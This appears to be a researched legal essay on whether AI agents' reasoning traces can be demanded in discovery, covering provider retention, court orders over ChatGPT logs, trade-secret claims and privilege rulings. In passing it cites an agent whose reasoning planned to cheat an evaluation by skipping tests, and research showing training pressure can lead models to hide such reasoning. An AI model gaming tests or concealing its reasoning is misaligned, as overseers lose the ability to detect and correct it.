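# Should the Reasoning Traces of AI Agents Be Discoverable Evidence When Agents Cause Harm?

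## What is a reasoning trace, and what would it mean to make it discoverable?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal with little human direction by taking actions such as searching databases, editing files, booking freight or sending payments. Before it acts, the model often generates text in which it restates the task, compares options and checks intermediate results. This text is the reasoning trace. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, and model developers call it "thinking" or "reasoning".

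Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant material. When an agent's action harms someone, the injured party has reason to want the trace, since it may contain the last thing the model wrote before the harm. Accident investigators want it too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. The paper adds that public incident databases usually lack such text, because reporting is voluntary and the text can be sensitive. Whether a court could order someone to produce a trace depends first on who has it and in what form.

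### How an agent run unfolds

An agent combines a model with a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every task), a set of tools, and what Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs and connects its outputs to the tools. The provider is the company that develops the model and usually runs it on its own servers. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own business.

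*Thinking Mode*, a guide for developers from the Chinese provider DeepSeek, includes a short sample run. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model first writes, in its reasoning, that it needs tomorrow's date, and then outputs a request for a tool that gives the current date. The customer's software runs the tool and sends back the result, 19 April 2026. In a second passage of reasoning, the model works out that tomorrow is the 20th, and it then requests the forecast for that day. The result is "cloudy", with 7 to 13°C. After a third passage of reasoning, two sentences long, the model writes its answer to the user.

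One trivial question has produced three pieces of reasoning, two tool calls and two results. A commercial agent may repeat this loop many times, which is why *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent incident as a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and interactions with the surroundings, whereas an incident with a simpler AI system may involve only a single input and output. A lawyer who asks for "the trace" is therefore asking for a series of notes from different points in the run, each recorded next to the action that followed it.

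The deployer's software sends the instruction to the provider, and the model generates its reasoning on the provider's servers. The provider then sends the tool call back to the deployer, whose software usually runs the tool and returns the result in the next request. (Providers host some tools themselves. Anthropic, for instance, keeps data from its code-execution service for up to 30 days, according to its *API and data retention*.) Both companies therefore handle the instruction, the calls, the results and the answer, at least briefly. The reasoning is the only item the provider can keep from the deployer altogether.

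The deployer's settings determine how much the agent log, the wider record of the run, contains. OpenAI's *Tracing* explains that logging is on by default for new agent sessions and covers each step's inputs, outputs, duration and status. In that product, "trace" means the agent log, not the reasoning text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a widely used logging standard, makes recording the system instructions and the model's messages opt-in. A deployer who kept the defaults may therefore be able to show that the agent called a model at 14:02, but not what the model wrote.

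### Who can read the trace, and who keeps it

DeepSeek returns the raw, unedited trace to the customer in a field alongside the answer. A deployer using that service can read the trace and file it like any other document.

The big American providers do not give customers a model's raw reasoning. No setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. A customer can ask for a reasoning summary, which a different model writes, but the newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. A deployer that never changed that default has an empty field in its log where the reasoning would be. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer is unreliable, since several of the newer models may refuse. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and supplies summaries only to customers who opt in, and Google did the same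 for its Gemini models as of June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. All three companies bill for the hidden text. OpenAI and Google also report its length, so a deployer can know that the model generated several thousand tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning before a decision, but not what they were.

After a tool result arrives, the model has to continue from its earlier reasoning, which the provider may not have stored. Anthropic therefore gives the customer the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software sends it back unchanged with the tool result, and Anthropic's server decrypts it. OpenAI does the same when the customer has chosen not to have responses stored, and Google attaches an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning to every thought step. This complicates discovery because a deployer may hold the whole raw trace but be unable to read it,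 while the provider, which can presumably read it for as long as it keeps the key, has no copy.

How long the provider keeps a readable copy varies by product. The periods in the table come from OpenAI's guide to its data controls, Anthropic's retention page, and two Anthropic help articles, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. "Covered Models" is Anthropic's term for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

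| Product | What the provider keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, abuse-monitoring logs | Some customer content, such as prompts and responses | Up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, Responses interface | Response data | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, hosted agents | The agent's saved state | Until deleted |
| Anthropic, most models | Prompts and outputs | Not kept by default |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
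| Anthropic, hosted agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic, flagged content | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |

The fourth row needs a caution, because the second help article says Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs "within 30 days", which is not quite the same as promising not to keep them. An opponent in a lawsuit would want to know which of the two actually happens on the servers. It is also not certain that these retention periods cover the raw trace, although both companies bill reasoning as output, which suggests that they do. OpenAI's system also lets a later request continue the reasoning of a stored response by citing that response's identifier. It is hard to see how that could work unless OpenAI keeps the reasoning, in some form, for as long as it keeps the response.

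Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or outputs after processing, with some exceptions. When customers buy the model through a cloud company, that company may hold the data. For example, when a customer uses a Covered Model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in that cloud. When Anthropic holds such data, its staff cannot read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers can, for example after an automated system flags something, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

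### Discovery, privilege and the duty to preserve

In American federal courts, a party to a lawsuit may obtain material that is relevant to the case, not privileged, and proportional to its needs, according to a law firm's briefing for companies, K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026). Proportionality means that a judge weighs the likely value of the material against the burden of producing it. The material can include emails, databases and machine records, and a party can also subpoena it from people and organizations outside the lawsuit.

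A privilege is a legal right to withhold relevant material because of the relationship or process that produced it. A familiar example is attorney-client privilege, which protects a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a company that told its lawyer how long a delivery took must still answer if the other side asks the same question.

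Once a company reasonably expects litigation, it has a duty to preserve material that may be relevant. Before then, it can generally delete records on its ordinary schedule, unless another law requires it to keep them. For AI tools, K&L Gates advises that the duty to preserve can mean switching off automatic deletion and exporting chat histories.

Courts distinguish between material that is discoverable, admissible, and public, though people often confuse the three. Material is discoverable if the other side can demand to see it. It is admissible if a judge will let the jury or the court consider it as evidence, which is a separate and later decision. A trace could easily be discoverable but not admissible, for example because the judge thinks jurors would misread it as a confession. Material handed over in discovery goes to the opposing party, not the public, often under a protective order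 that limits who may read it and what they may do with it. When a New York court made OpenAI produce millions of chat logs in a copyright case in 2025, it required references to users to be anonymous. If a trace does become public, it is usually because someone files it openly with the court or reads from it at trial. An objection to publishing traces is therefore not, by itself, an objection to making them discoverable.

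### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a haulier uses an AI agent, built on an outside provider's model, to plan its refrigerated deliveries. The agent reroutes a delivery of medicines to save money, after its reasoning trace records that the new route takes nine hours and that the cooling is rated for six. The goods spoil, and a clinic sues for $400,000. The haulier holds the tool-call log and a summary, while the provider holds the raw trace.

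The log can show what the agent did. The raw trace contains the agent's comparison of the nine hours with the six hours, just before it goes ahead, and a jury might well take that as evidence of a knowing risk rather than bad luck. The passage may not report what actually produced the choice, however. The summary may have kept the comparison or dropped it. If the clinic sues only the haulier, the haulier cannot read the most telling document in the dispute, and the company that can read it is not in the case. The example also assumes that the raw trace has survived. If the provider had deleted it after 30 days, a claim arriving in the sixth week would have come too late to obtain it.

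### Three views of the trace

One view is that the trace is an ordinary record. K&L Gates say parties must treat prompts, outputs and activity logs like any other electronic material, and that position extends easily to the reasoning text. The best argument for this view is that discovery depends on whether material is relevant to the dispute and worth the burden of producing, not on who or what wrote it. Suppose a human dispatcher had written "nine hours, cooling good for six" on a pad and sent the lorry anyway. The clinic could demand the pad. It seems odd that the haulier should be able to withhold the same sentence by replacing the dispatcher with software.

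Others would treat the trace as protected deliberation, like the confidential deliberations of judges, jurors and government officials. A model has no career to protect, so the usual worry about embarrassment doesn't apply to it directly, but it does apply to the people who train it. If any awkward sentence in a trace can be used as evidence, they have a motive to train models to write fewer of them. Ezell and colleagues point to 2025 experiments by Baker and others in which strong training pressure on the chain of thought, such as a penalty for reasoning about how to cheat, could lead models to hide the behaviour. On this argument, a privilege keeps traces candid, so that engineers can use them to catch harmful plans before agents carry them out.

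The remaining view is that the trace is temporary computation that nobody has to keep. A spreadsheet calculates intermediate values to reach a total, and no one saves them. A model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, according to OpenAI, and an agent may produce a great many responses a day. Storing all of it costs money and accumulates personal and commercial information that could be stolen. Even K&L Gates, who want relevant AI data preserved, think it rarely reasonable or proportional to preserve all of it. Those who hold this view can also argue that the law judges conduct, which the clinic can prove without the trace because other records show the route the agent chose, the rating of the cooling unit and the state of the medicines on arrival.

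## Do existing discovery rules already reach reasoning traces, and from whom?

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in American federal courts, very probably cover a stored reasoning trace, although they do not mention AI. It is less clear who would have to hand the trace over. In the delivery case, the clinic has sued the haulier, but the raw trace is on the provider's servers.

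As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on a demand for a model's reasoning trace. The nearest rulings concern what people typed into AI tools and what the tools produced. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a recent one. A federal judge held that an expert witness's side had to disclose the prompts her team had used to select documents for her, because the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions. But people wrote those prompts, and whether the same rules reach a model's trace is still unsettled.

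### What Rules 26 and 34 require

Rule 34(a) lets one party demand documents and electronically stored information from another, which is more than European courts generally allow. It covers data in any medium from which someone can get information, even if the party holding it must first translate it into usable form. This includes both a summary in the haulier's log and a raw trace on a provider's server. If the provider deleted the reasoning as soon as the model finished, Rule 34 does not generally require anyone to create a new record of it. Rerunning the agent on the same order would not replace the lost reasoning, since a model can write different reasoning each time.

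Rule 26(b)(1) adds the tests of relevance, privilege and proportionality. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, explained in *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025) that the party seeking the material must show relevance and proportionality before the other side has to prove undue burden.

The trace's relevance depends on what the clinic claims. If the clinic pleads negligence, the passage comparing nine hours with six is directly relevant to whether the haulier's system had information showing the danger. If it sues on a contract that promised delivery at a safe temperature, the haulier is liable whatever the agent wrote, so the trace may hardly matter.

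Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* summarizes proportionality as covering the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The rule also lists the parties' relative access to the information, which helps the clinic a good deal because it has none.

Rule 34 covers only what the responding party has in its "possession, custody, or control", so a haulier that cannot read the raw trace will argue that it does not have to produce it.

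### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

When the provider is the defendant, control is not in doubt, and the parties argue instead about relevance, burden and privacy. They did so in *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, which combines 16 suits by news organisations and authors over the use of their work to train ChatGPT.

The news organisations asked for chat logs related to their content in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search them. It compresses old conversations and moves them offline, so finding every mention of The New York Times would have meant decompressing billions of them. The two sides therefore haggled over a sample. The plaintiffs proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and in the end accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million. (National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) puts that at 0.5%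 of the logs, which cannot be right if OpenAI holds tens of billions, as the same article reports. The share is a tenth of one percent or less.)

In October 2025, the plaintiffs and OpenAI disagreed about what the sample was for. The plaintiffs wanted all of it, but OpenAI offered to search it and produce only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' works. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes this as a change of position, while OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to produce the whole sample.

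In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, Wang found that it did not matter which side was right about the agreement. OpenAI had spent more than two months stripping identifying details from the conversations, a protective order was already in force, and the company had not explained why these were inadequate. She also pointed to a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records to music publishers. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so nobody had weighed the privacy of Anthropic's users. The News Plaintiffs (2025) answered that privacy was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

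Wang refused in early December, this time explaining more fully why the conversations were relevant. Those that reproduce the plaintiffs' articles are relevant to their claim of copying. The rest show what else people do with ChatGPT, which is relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

OpenAI had already taken its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, on 24 November. After Wang's refusal, Stein told the company to update its arguments, and OpenAI (2025) did so in a memorandum of 10 December. The company's de-identification process removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers, but it was not designed to remove source code, trading strategies or medical details. It may also fail to hide who is speaking. After AOL published the searches of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them. The people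 whose conversations OpenAI had to produce were not parties and had no chance to object. By the plaintiffs' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contained their content. OpenAI proposed to find those conversations by matching sequences of words and to describe the others with automated classifiers, so that no one on the plaintiffs' side would need to read them.

OpenAI's main precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations that nobody had screened for relevance.

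Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, ruling that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (quoted in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He found that the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order together gave users enough protection, and that no authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, he distinguished *Rajaratnam* because it concerned covert and possibly illegal recordings, whereas ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. Because Stein was reviewing for clear error, another judge could strike the balance differently.

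OpenAI's proposal had some support in the text of Rule 26, which tells judges to limit discovery when a less burdensome source exists. But OpenAI would have run the search, and the plaintiffs could not have checked what it missed. That risk seems more concrete since July 2026, when the plaintiffs asked for sanctions. They accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

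The conversations consisted of prompts and outputs, so none of these orders rules on reasoning traces. Still, if a judge can order production of millions of conversations with no particular connection to the plaintiffs, it is hard to see how the trace of the run that caused the harm could be irrelevant. Stein's point about voluntary disclosure applies less well to traces, because users choose what they type but not what the model then writes about them, which they may never see. A trace might contain a guess that the user is ill or lying. Removing the user's name would not remove the guess, and a reader who identified the user from the remaining text would know whom it was about.

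### Why the Times kept its own prompts

Seven weeks before Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million conversations, she refused to make The New York Times produce its staff's conversations with ChatExplorer, an internal tool built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted every prompt and reply.

Wang refused mainly on grounds of relevance. Fair use depends on what OpenAI did with the Times's articles, not on what Times employees did with OpenAI's models. Nobody disputed that the employees used the tool for ordinary work, so the logs would only have confirmed an agreed fact. Wang added that production would have been disproportionate in any case. The Times had more than 80,000 log entries and said it would have to check each one for attorney-client privilege and for the privilege that protects reporters' sources. At one minute per entry, the review would take 1,333 hours, or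 about 11 weeks for two lawyers each working 60 hours a week. At $750 an hour, it would cost about $1 million.

OpenAI complained that this "gets it backwards", since a party to the case had kept its chats private while people outside the case could not. The complaint has some force on burden, because OpenAI had also warned that its users' conversations included privileged material, and nobody was going to read 20 million of them to find it. But it does not answer the main ground of the refusal, which was that the defendants' conduct was at issue and not the Times's.

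Later rulings suggest that defendants can get discovery into plaintiffs' use of AI when the request is narrower. In June 2026 a California magistrate judge ordered three film studios to give Midjourney, an image generator they are suing, some data on their own AI use but refused the broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. A New York magistrate judge ordered news publishers to give the AI company Cohere their newsroom policies on AI, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

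The Times ruling would give the haulier little help, because the alleged wrong is its own agent's conduct. But the haulier might be able to use a footnote in which Wang observed that if the defendants wanted the chats for their content and not merely to prove use, they were assuming that the model's replies were to some degree truthful and reliable. Anyone who wants a reasoning trace to learn about an agent's choice makes the same assumption.

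### When only the provider can read the trace

The clinic needs a different legal route for each part of the record.

| Material | Who has it | The clinic's route |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, route, cooling data | Haulier | Rule 34 request |
| Reasoning summary | Haulier, if it switched summaries on | Rule 34 request |
| Encrypted reasoning | Haulier, which cannot read it | Rule 34 request, then the provider's key |
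| Raw trace | Provider, if it kept one | Rule 45 subpoena, or suing the provider |

A haulier that lacks the raw trace might still "control" it. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* describes three tests of control that American courts apply, based on a commentary by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group. Some courts ask whether the party has a legal right to obtain the record on demand. Others ask the same but also require the party to tell its opponent about material that outsiders hold. The rest ask whether the party could get the record in practice.

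The haulier probably passes none of these tests for the raw trace. Its contract gives it no right to the text, since the large American providers offer no setting that returns it, and a small customer is unlikely to get it on request. In a court that requires notice, the haulier would at least have to tell the clinic where the trace is.

A larger deployer could negotiate a right to access the traces after an incident. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means* (2025) notes that contract terms on data ownership, confidentiality and notice can affect what a company is able to produce. But a right of access also gives the deployer control of the traces in the legal sense, so some deployers will prefer not to have it, because they would then have to produce traces that may lose them the case.

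The haulier would have to hand over the encrypted copy, but only the provider can read it. A judge could order the haulier to send the file to the provider and the provider to decrypt it. The provider might object that a subpoena covers records it already has and does not require it to perform a service, and no ruling settles the question.

Rule 45 would govern a subpoena to the provider. The clinic has to file suit before it can serve one, and a letter asking the provider to keep the trace in the meantime does not by itself bind the provider. The rule also protects non-parties more than parties. The judge must shield a non-party from significant expense, and may cancel or narrow a subpoena that would expose a trade secret.

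Another obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that generally bars covered communications and storage services from giving the contents of stored messages to civil litigants. Litigants usually get around it by obtaining the account holder's consent. Here the account holder is the haulier, and a judge can press it to consent. The bar does not cover metadata such as timings and token counts. It is unsettled whether the Act applies to agent providers at all, and whether reasoning that a model writes for its own use counts as a "communication". OpenAI did not rely on the Act in its December 2025 memorandum, although it was trying to withhold the contents of conversations. That may be because users send their prompts to OpenAI itself, which makes the company a party to the exchange and not just its carrier.

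The clinic could avoid most of this by suing the provider as well. *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026) describes twelve product liability cases against OpenAI that a California court coordinated in February 2026. As a defendant, OpenAI has to answer ordinary discovery requests under California's rules. But the clinic would need a plausible claim that the model was defective, and its best evidence for that claim may be the trace it is trying to get.

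### What Amazon v. Perplexity decided

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI agent called the Assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission, and in March 2026 a district judge barred it from the site. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban.

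The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, or its California counterpart. Both laws concern whoever "accesses" a computer, and on these facts that was the user. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's own computer then communicates with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* stresses that the ruling is narrow. It concerns the likely outcome on a preliminary record and leaves contract and tort claims open. The result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose servers contact the website directly.

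The court decided nothing about discovery. ComplexDiscovery infers that companies in Amazon's position may now sue users instead of toolmakers, in which case the firm with the fullest record of what the agent did would not be a party to the lawsuit. That is a reasonable prediction about who will be sued, but it doesn't follow from the holding, because "access" in an anti-hacking statute and "control" in Rule 34 are separate questions, and a user can be responsible for an act whose record belongs to someone else. Amazon itself doesn't face this problem because Perplexity is still a defendant in its case, so Amazon can ask it for the agent's logs directly.

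### Trade secrets and protective orders

A provider that withholds raw reasoning even from paying customers will probably call it a trade secret when subpoenaed. American judges have dealt with similar claims in criminal cases, with mixed results. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) compares several of these cases.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence that a judge had set with help from COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores the risk of reoffending. Loomis could not examine how the program calculated his score. The court held that it was enough that he could dispute the inputs and the score, and that studies had found the program reasonably accurate, but it required future reports to include a written warning about the program's limits. A haulier or provider could similarly argue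 that the clinic already has the order, the cooling rating and the route, and does not need to see the agent's reasoning.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court gave the defence access, under a protective order, to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. The developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof that the program worked. The court also had the example of FST, a comparable program in which a code audit had found an undocumented step that overstated the likelihood of guilt. This reasoning is a problem for a provider that offers a reasoning summary but withholds the raw trace, because the summary is also an interested company's account of the evidence.

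The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has argued that courts in criminal cases accept secrecy claims too readily and give little consideration to the defendant's rights. She thinks criminal courts should recognise no special privilege for trade secrets, since protective orders can deal with the risk of leaks. The clinic can't make the constitutional part of her argument because it has no liberty at stake, but it can also argue that a protective order would deal with the risk of leaks.

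Civil courts already protect secrets more valuable than a single reasoning trace. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a judge in a copyright case brought by authors ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset under a sealed security protocol, and the court in the Times's case allowed examination of ChatGPT's source code under secure conditions. Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* reports that lawyers have borrowed these arrangements from older software disputes and adapted them to the scale of AI data.

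The provider's claim to secrecy is stronger when more traces are requested. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a single passage about a refrigerated lorry, but tens of thousands of raw traces could help it train an imitation of the model. That justifies limiting how many traces leave the provider and who may read them, but not withholding the trace from the day of the incident.

### How claimants lose the evidence

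Cen and colleagues find that many AI cases settle or end before a court reaches the merits because the decisive facts stay with the defendant. Defendants argue that the claimant has not shown a need for the material, and that producing it would cost too much or expose secrets and private data. Together, these objections trap the claimant, who needs to see the evidence to justify the request for it.

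One way to resist disclosure is to describe the software as a mere aid. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant wanted material from Chinook, a tool that condenses applications for immigration officers. The authorities presented it as a way of displaying information. The officers deleted its spreadsheets daily, and the court found their working notes irrelevant. A haulier whose dispatcher clicked "approve" on the agent's route could similarly argue that the dispatcher made the decision and the agent's notes are irrelevant.

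A party that wins access to evidence may still struggle to examine it. OpenAI gave the Times's lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours on the work, their programs and search results were lost from one of the machines, and each side blamed the other. Cen and colleagues say that claimants lack expertise, computing power and infrastructure, as well as models, data, documentation and logs.

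They propose a test for when a court should grant access. The test ends immediately if the claimant could prove the case with what it already has, or could not prove it even with everything the defendant has. Otherwise, the court compares the benefit and risk of access in money. The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access by other means, and the risk is what the defendant stands to lose by granting it. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the events behind the claim.

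The money figures would be guesswork in most cases, but the first step is useful. The clinic can probably prove simple negligence from the route and the cooling rating, so its request would fail this test. Its request would be stronger if it alleged that the haulier knew of the danger and went ahead, or that the model was defective, because the other records do not settle either point.

The paper's most practical idea is that one kind of access can often replace another. A provider unwilling to release thousands of traces might offer a representative sample, or let an expert query the full set under supervision.

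### One run, 90,000 runs or a sample

Suppose the haulier's agent completes 90,000 runs a year. The clinic could ask for the incident run, all 90,000, or a random sample of 400. Wang's rate of $750 an hour can be used to estimate roughly what it would cost to have lawyers read them. The table gives one estimate at one minute per run and another at a slower pace, because one minute is optimistic for an agent that writes several passages of reasoning.

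| Request | Runs | Cost at 1 minute each | Cost at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident | 1 | $12.50 | $125 |
| Random sample | 400 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Full year | 90,000 | $1,125,000 | $11,250,000 |

In a dispute over $400,000, a judge would almost certainly allow the first if the trace exists and is relevant. The judge would almost certainly refuse the last, because reading a full year of traces would cost nearly three times the claim even at the optimistic reading speed.

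The sample can show whether the agent ignored limits often enough that the haulier ought to have noticed, which the incident run alone cannot. Suppose the agent recorded a limit and then exceeded it in 20 of the 400 runs, or 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or about 1.1 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2 points either way at 95% confidence. The rate for the whole year is then probably between 3% and 7%, or roughly 2,600 to 6,400 runs. Reading every run would give an exact number, but it would cost more than 200 times as much and rarely change the verdict.

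The same arithmetic explains why the OpenAI plaintiffs needed millions of conversations. At the rates they estimated, 20 million conversations would contain between 200 and 1,200 that reproduced their work, and a sample of 400 would almost certainly contain none. Even a fault that occurs in one run in a thousand has a 67% chance of not appearing in 400 runs. A clean sample therefore would not rule out a rare fault, and the haulier should not be allowed to present it as if it did.

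The sample also has to be random, and neither side will trust the other to draw it. Sony Music and the AI music company Udio hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative sample of Udio's prompt and output logs. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 a New York judge ordered Udio to produce the sample by 18 December.

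The haulier has a good answer to part of this request. A short program could compare route times with cooling ratings in the tool-call logs for all 90,000 runs and show exactly how often the agent broke the limit, without a lawyer reading any reasoning. Only the traces could show how often the agent had written down the limit before breaking it. If the provider deletes raw traces after 30 days, traces from only about 7,400 runs would exist at any moment, and the sample could cover only the month before someone stopped the deletion.

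## Can a trace be protected as a lawyer's work product or a confidential communication?

Even if the trace is relevant and cheap to produce, the haulier can withhold it if attorney-client privilege or the work product doctrine applies. The doctrine shields material that a party or its lawyer prepares because of a lawsuit. Neither is likely to cover the trace of the delivery run, since the agent wrote it to plan a route. The question is harder when a lawyer uses an agent, orders tests of one, or questions one after an accident.

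### What the two protections cover

The work product doctrine comes from *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). After a tugboat sank and five of its crew drowned, the owners' lawyer interviewed the survivors. A lawyer for the family of one of the dead men demanded their statements and his notes. The Supreme Court refused to order them handed over, because the survivors had already testified at a public hearing and the family's lawyer could interview them too. The justices also thought that lawyers who expected to hand over their notes would stop writing things down.

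Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) protects documents prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for" a party or its representative. The protection has two levels. An opponent can obtain fact work product, such as measurements or a witness's recorded account, by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Judges very rarely order the disclosure of opinion work product, which consists of the mental impressions, conclusions and legal theories of a lawyer or other representative.

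The leading ruling on attorney-client privilege inside companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A drug company's lawyers had questioned employees about suspected payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees, including those well below senior management, tell company lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. But the tax authorities could still ask the same employees what had happened. *United States v. Kovel* (1961) extended the privilege to an accountant working for a law firm. The appeals court compared the accountant to an interpreter who helps the lawyer understand the client, and said that the privilege does not apply when the client wants only accounting services.

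A party can lose either protection by sharing the material, but the tests differ. Sharing it with an outsider generally waives attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection survives unless the party discloses the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes an adversary likely to obtain it. The difference matters for AI agents because the provider, an outsider, usually has the trace from the start.

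### Do Heppner and Warner conflict?

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) decided whether prosecutors could read a defendant's exchanges with Claude. The government had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defences and later gave the reports to his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home.

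Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, found no attorney-client privilege, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner was seeking legal advice. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have served the same role as the accountant in *Kovel*. But they had not, and giving them the documents afterwards could not make the documents privileged.

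Rakoff also rejected the work product claim. Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect that strategy when Heppner made them. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, so it does not cover what a client writes on his own initiative.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan seemed to rule the other way. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Patti, 2026), a plaintiff was suing her employer without a lawyer, and Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti denied the request because it came too late and the material was at best marginally relevant. He added that the material was work product anyway, and that Warner had not waived the protection by using ChatGPT, since AI programs are "tools, not persons".

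The outcomes of Patti's and Rakoff's rulings are compatible. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege, and Rakoff's discussion of the privacy policy concerns only that privilege. Warner was also acting as her own lawyer, so even a rule that protects only lawyers' thinking could cover her.

Patti's and Rakoff's reasoning is harder to reconcile. National Law Review attributes the *Heppner* ruling to two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer. But Rakoff also rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 civil decision that had applied work product protection to a party's own communications without requiring a lawyer to have directed them. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that his approach departs from civil rulings that follow the words "party or its representative" in Rule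 26(b)(3). A manager who consults a chatbot about a threatened lawsuit, without asking the company's lawyer, might therefore keep the exchange private under Patti's approach but not under Rakoff's. In a civil case the exchange should be protected, because the rule expressly covers what a party prepares. Rakoff was deciding a criminal case, where that rule doesn't apply.

### The rulings since

Later civil rulings have mostly favoured the person using the AI. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado employment case, Dominguez Braswell (2026) allowed a plaintiff without a lawyer to claim work-product protection for his use of AI. But the plaintiff had to name any tool he had used with V2X's confidential information. National Law Review's *A Third Court Addresses AI Privilege and Protective Order Issues* (2026) explains that naming the tool would not reveal his strategy.

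The plaintiffs in a New York business dispute subpoenaed the defendant's AI provider for the prompts, uploads and outputs behind his court filings. The defendant, who had no lawyer, compared his use of the tool to making notes on a legal pad. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, quashed the subpoena. For the clinic, the ruling implies that a subpoena to the provider does not get around the haulier's work product claim, if the haulier has one.

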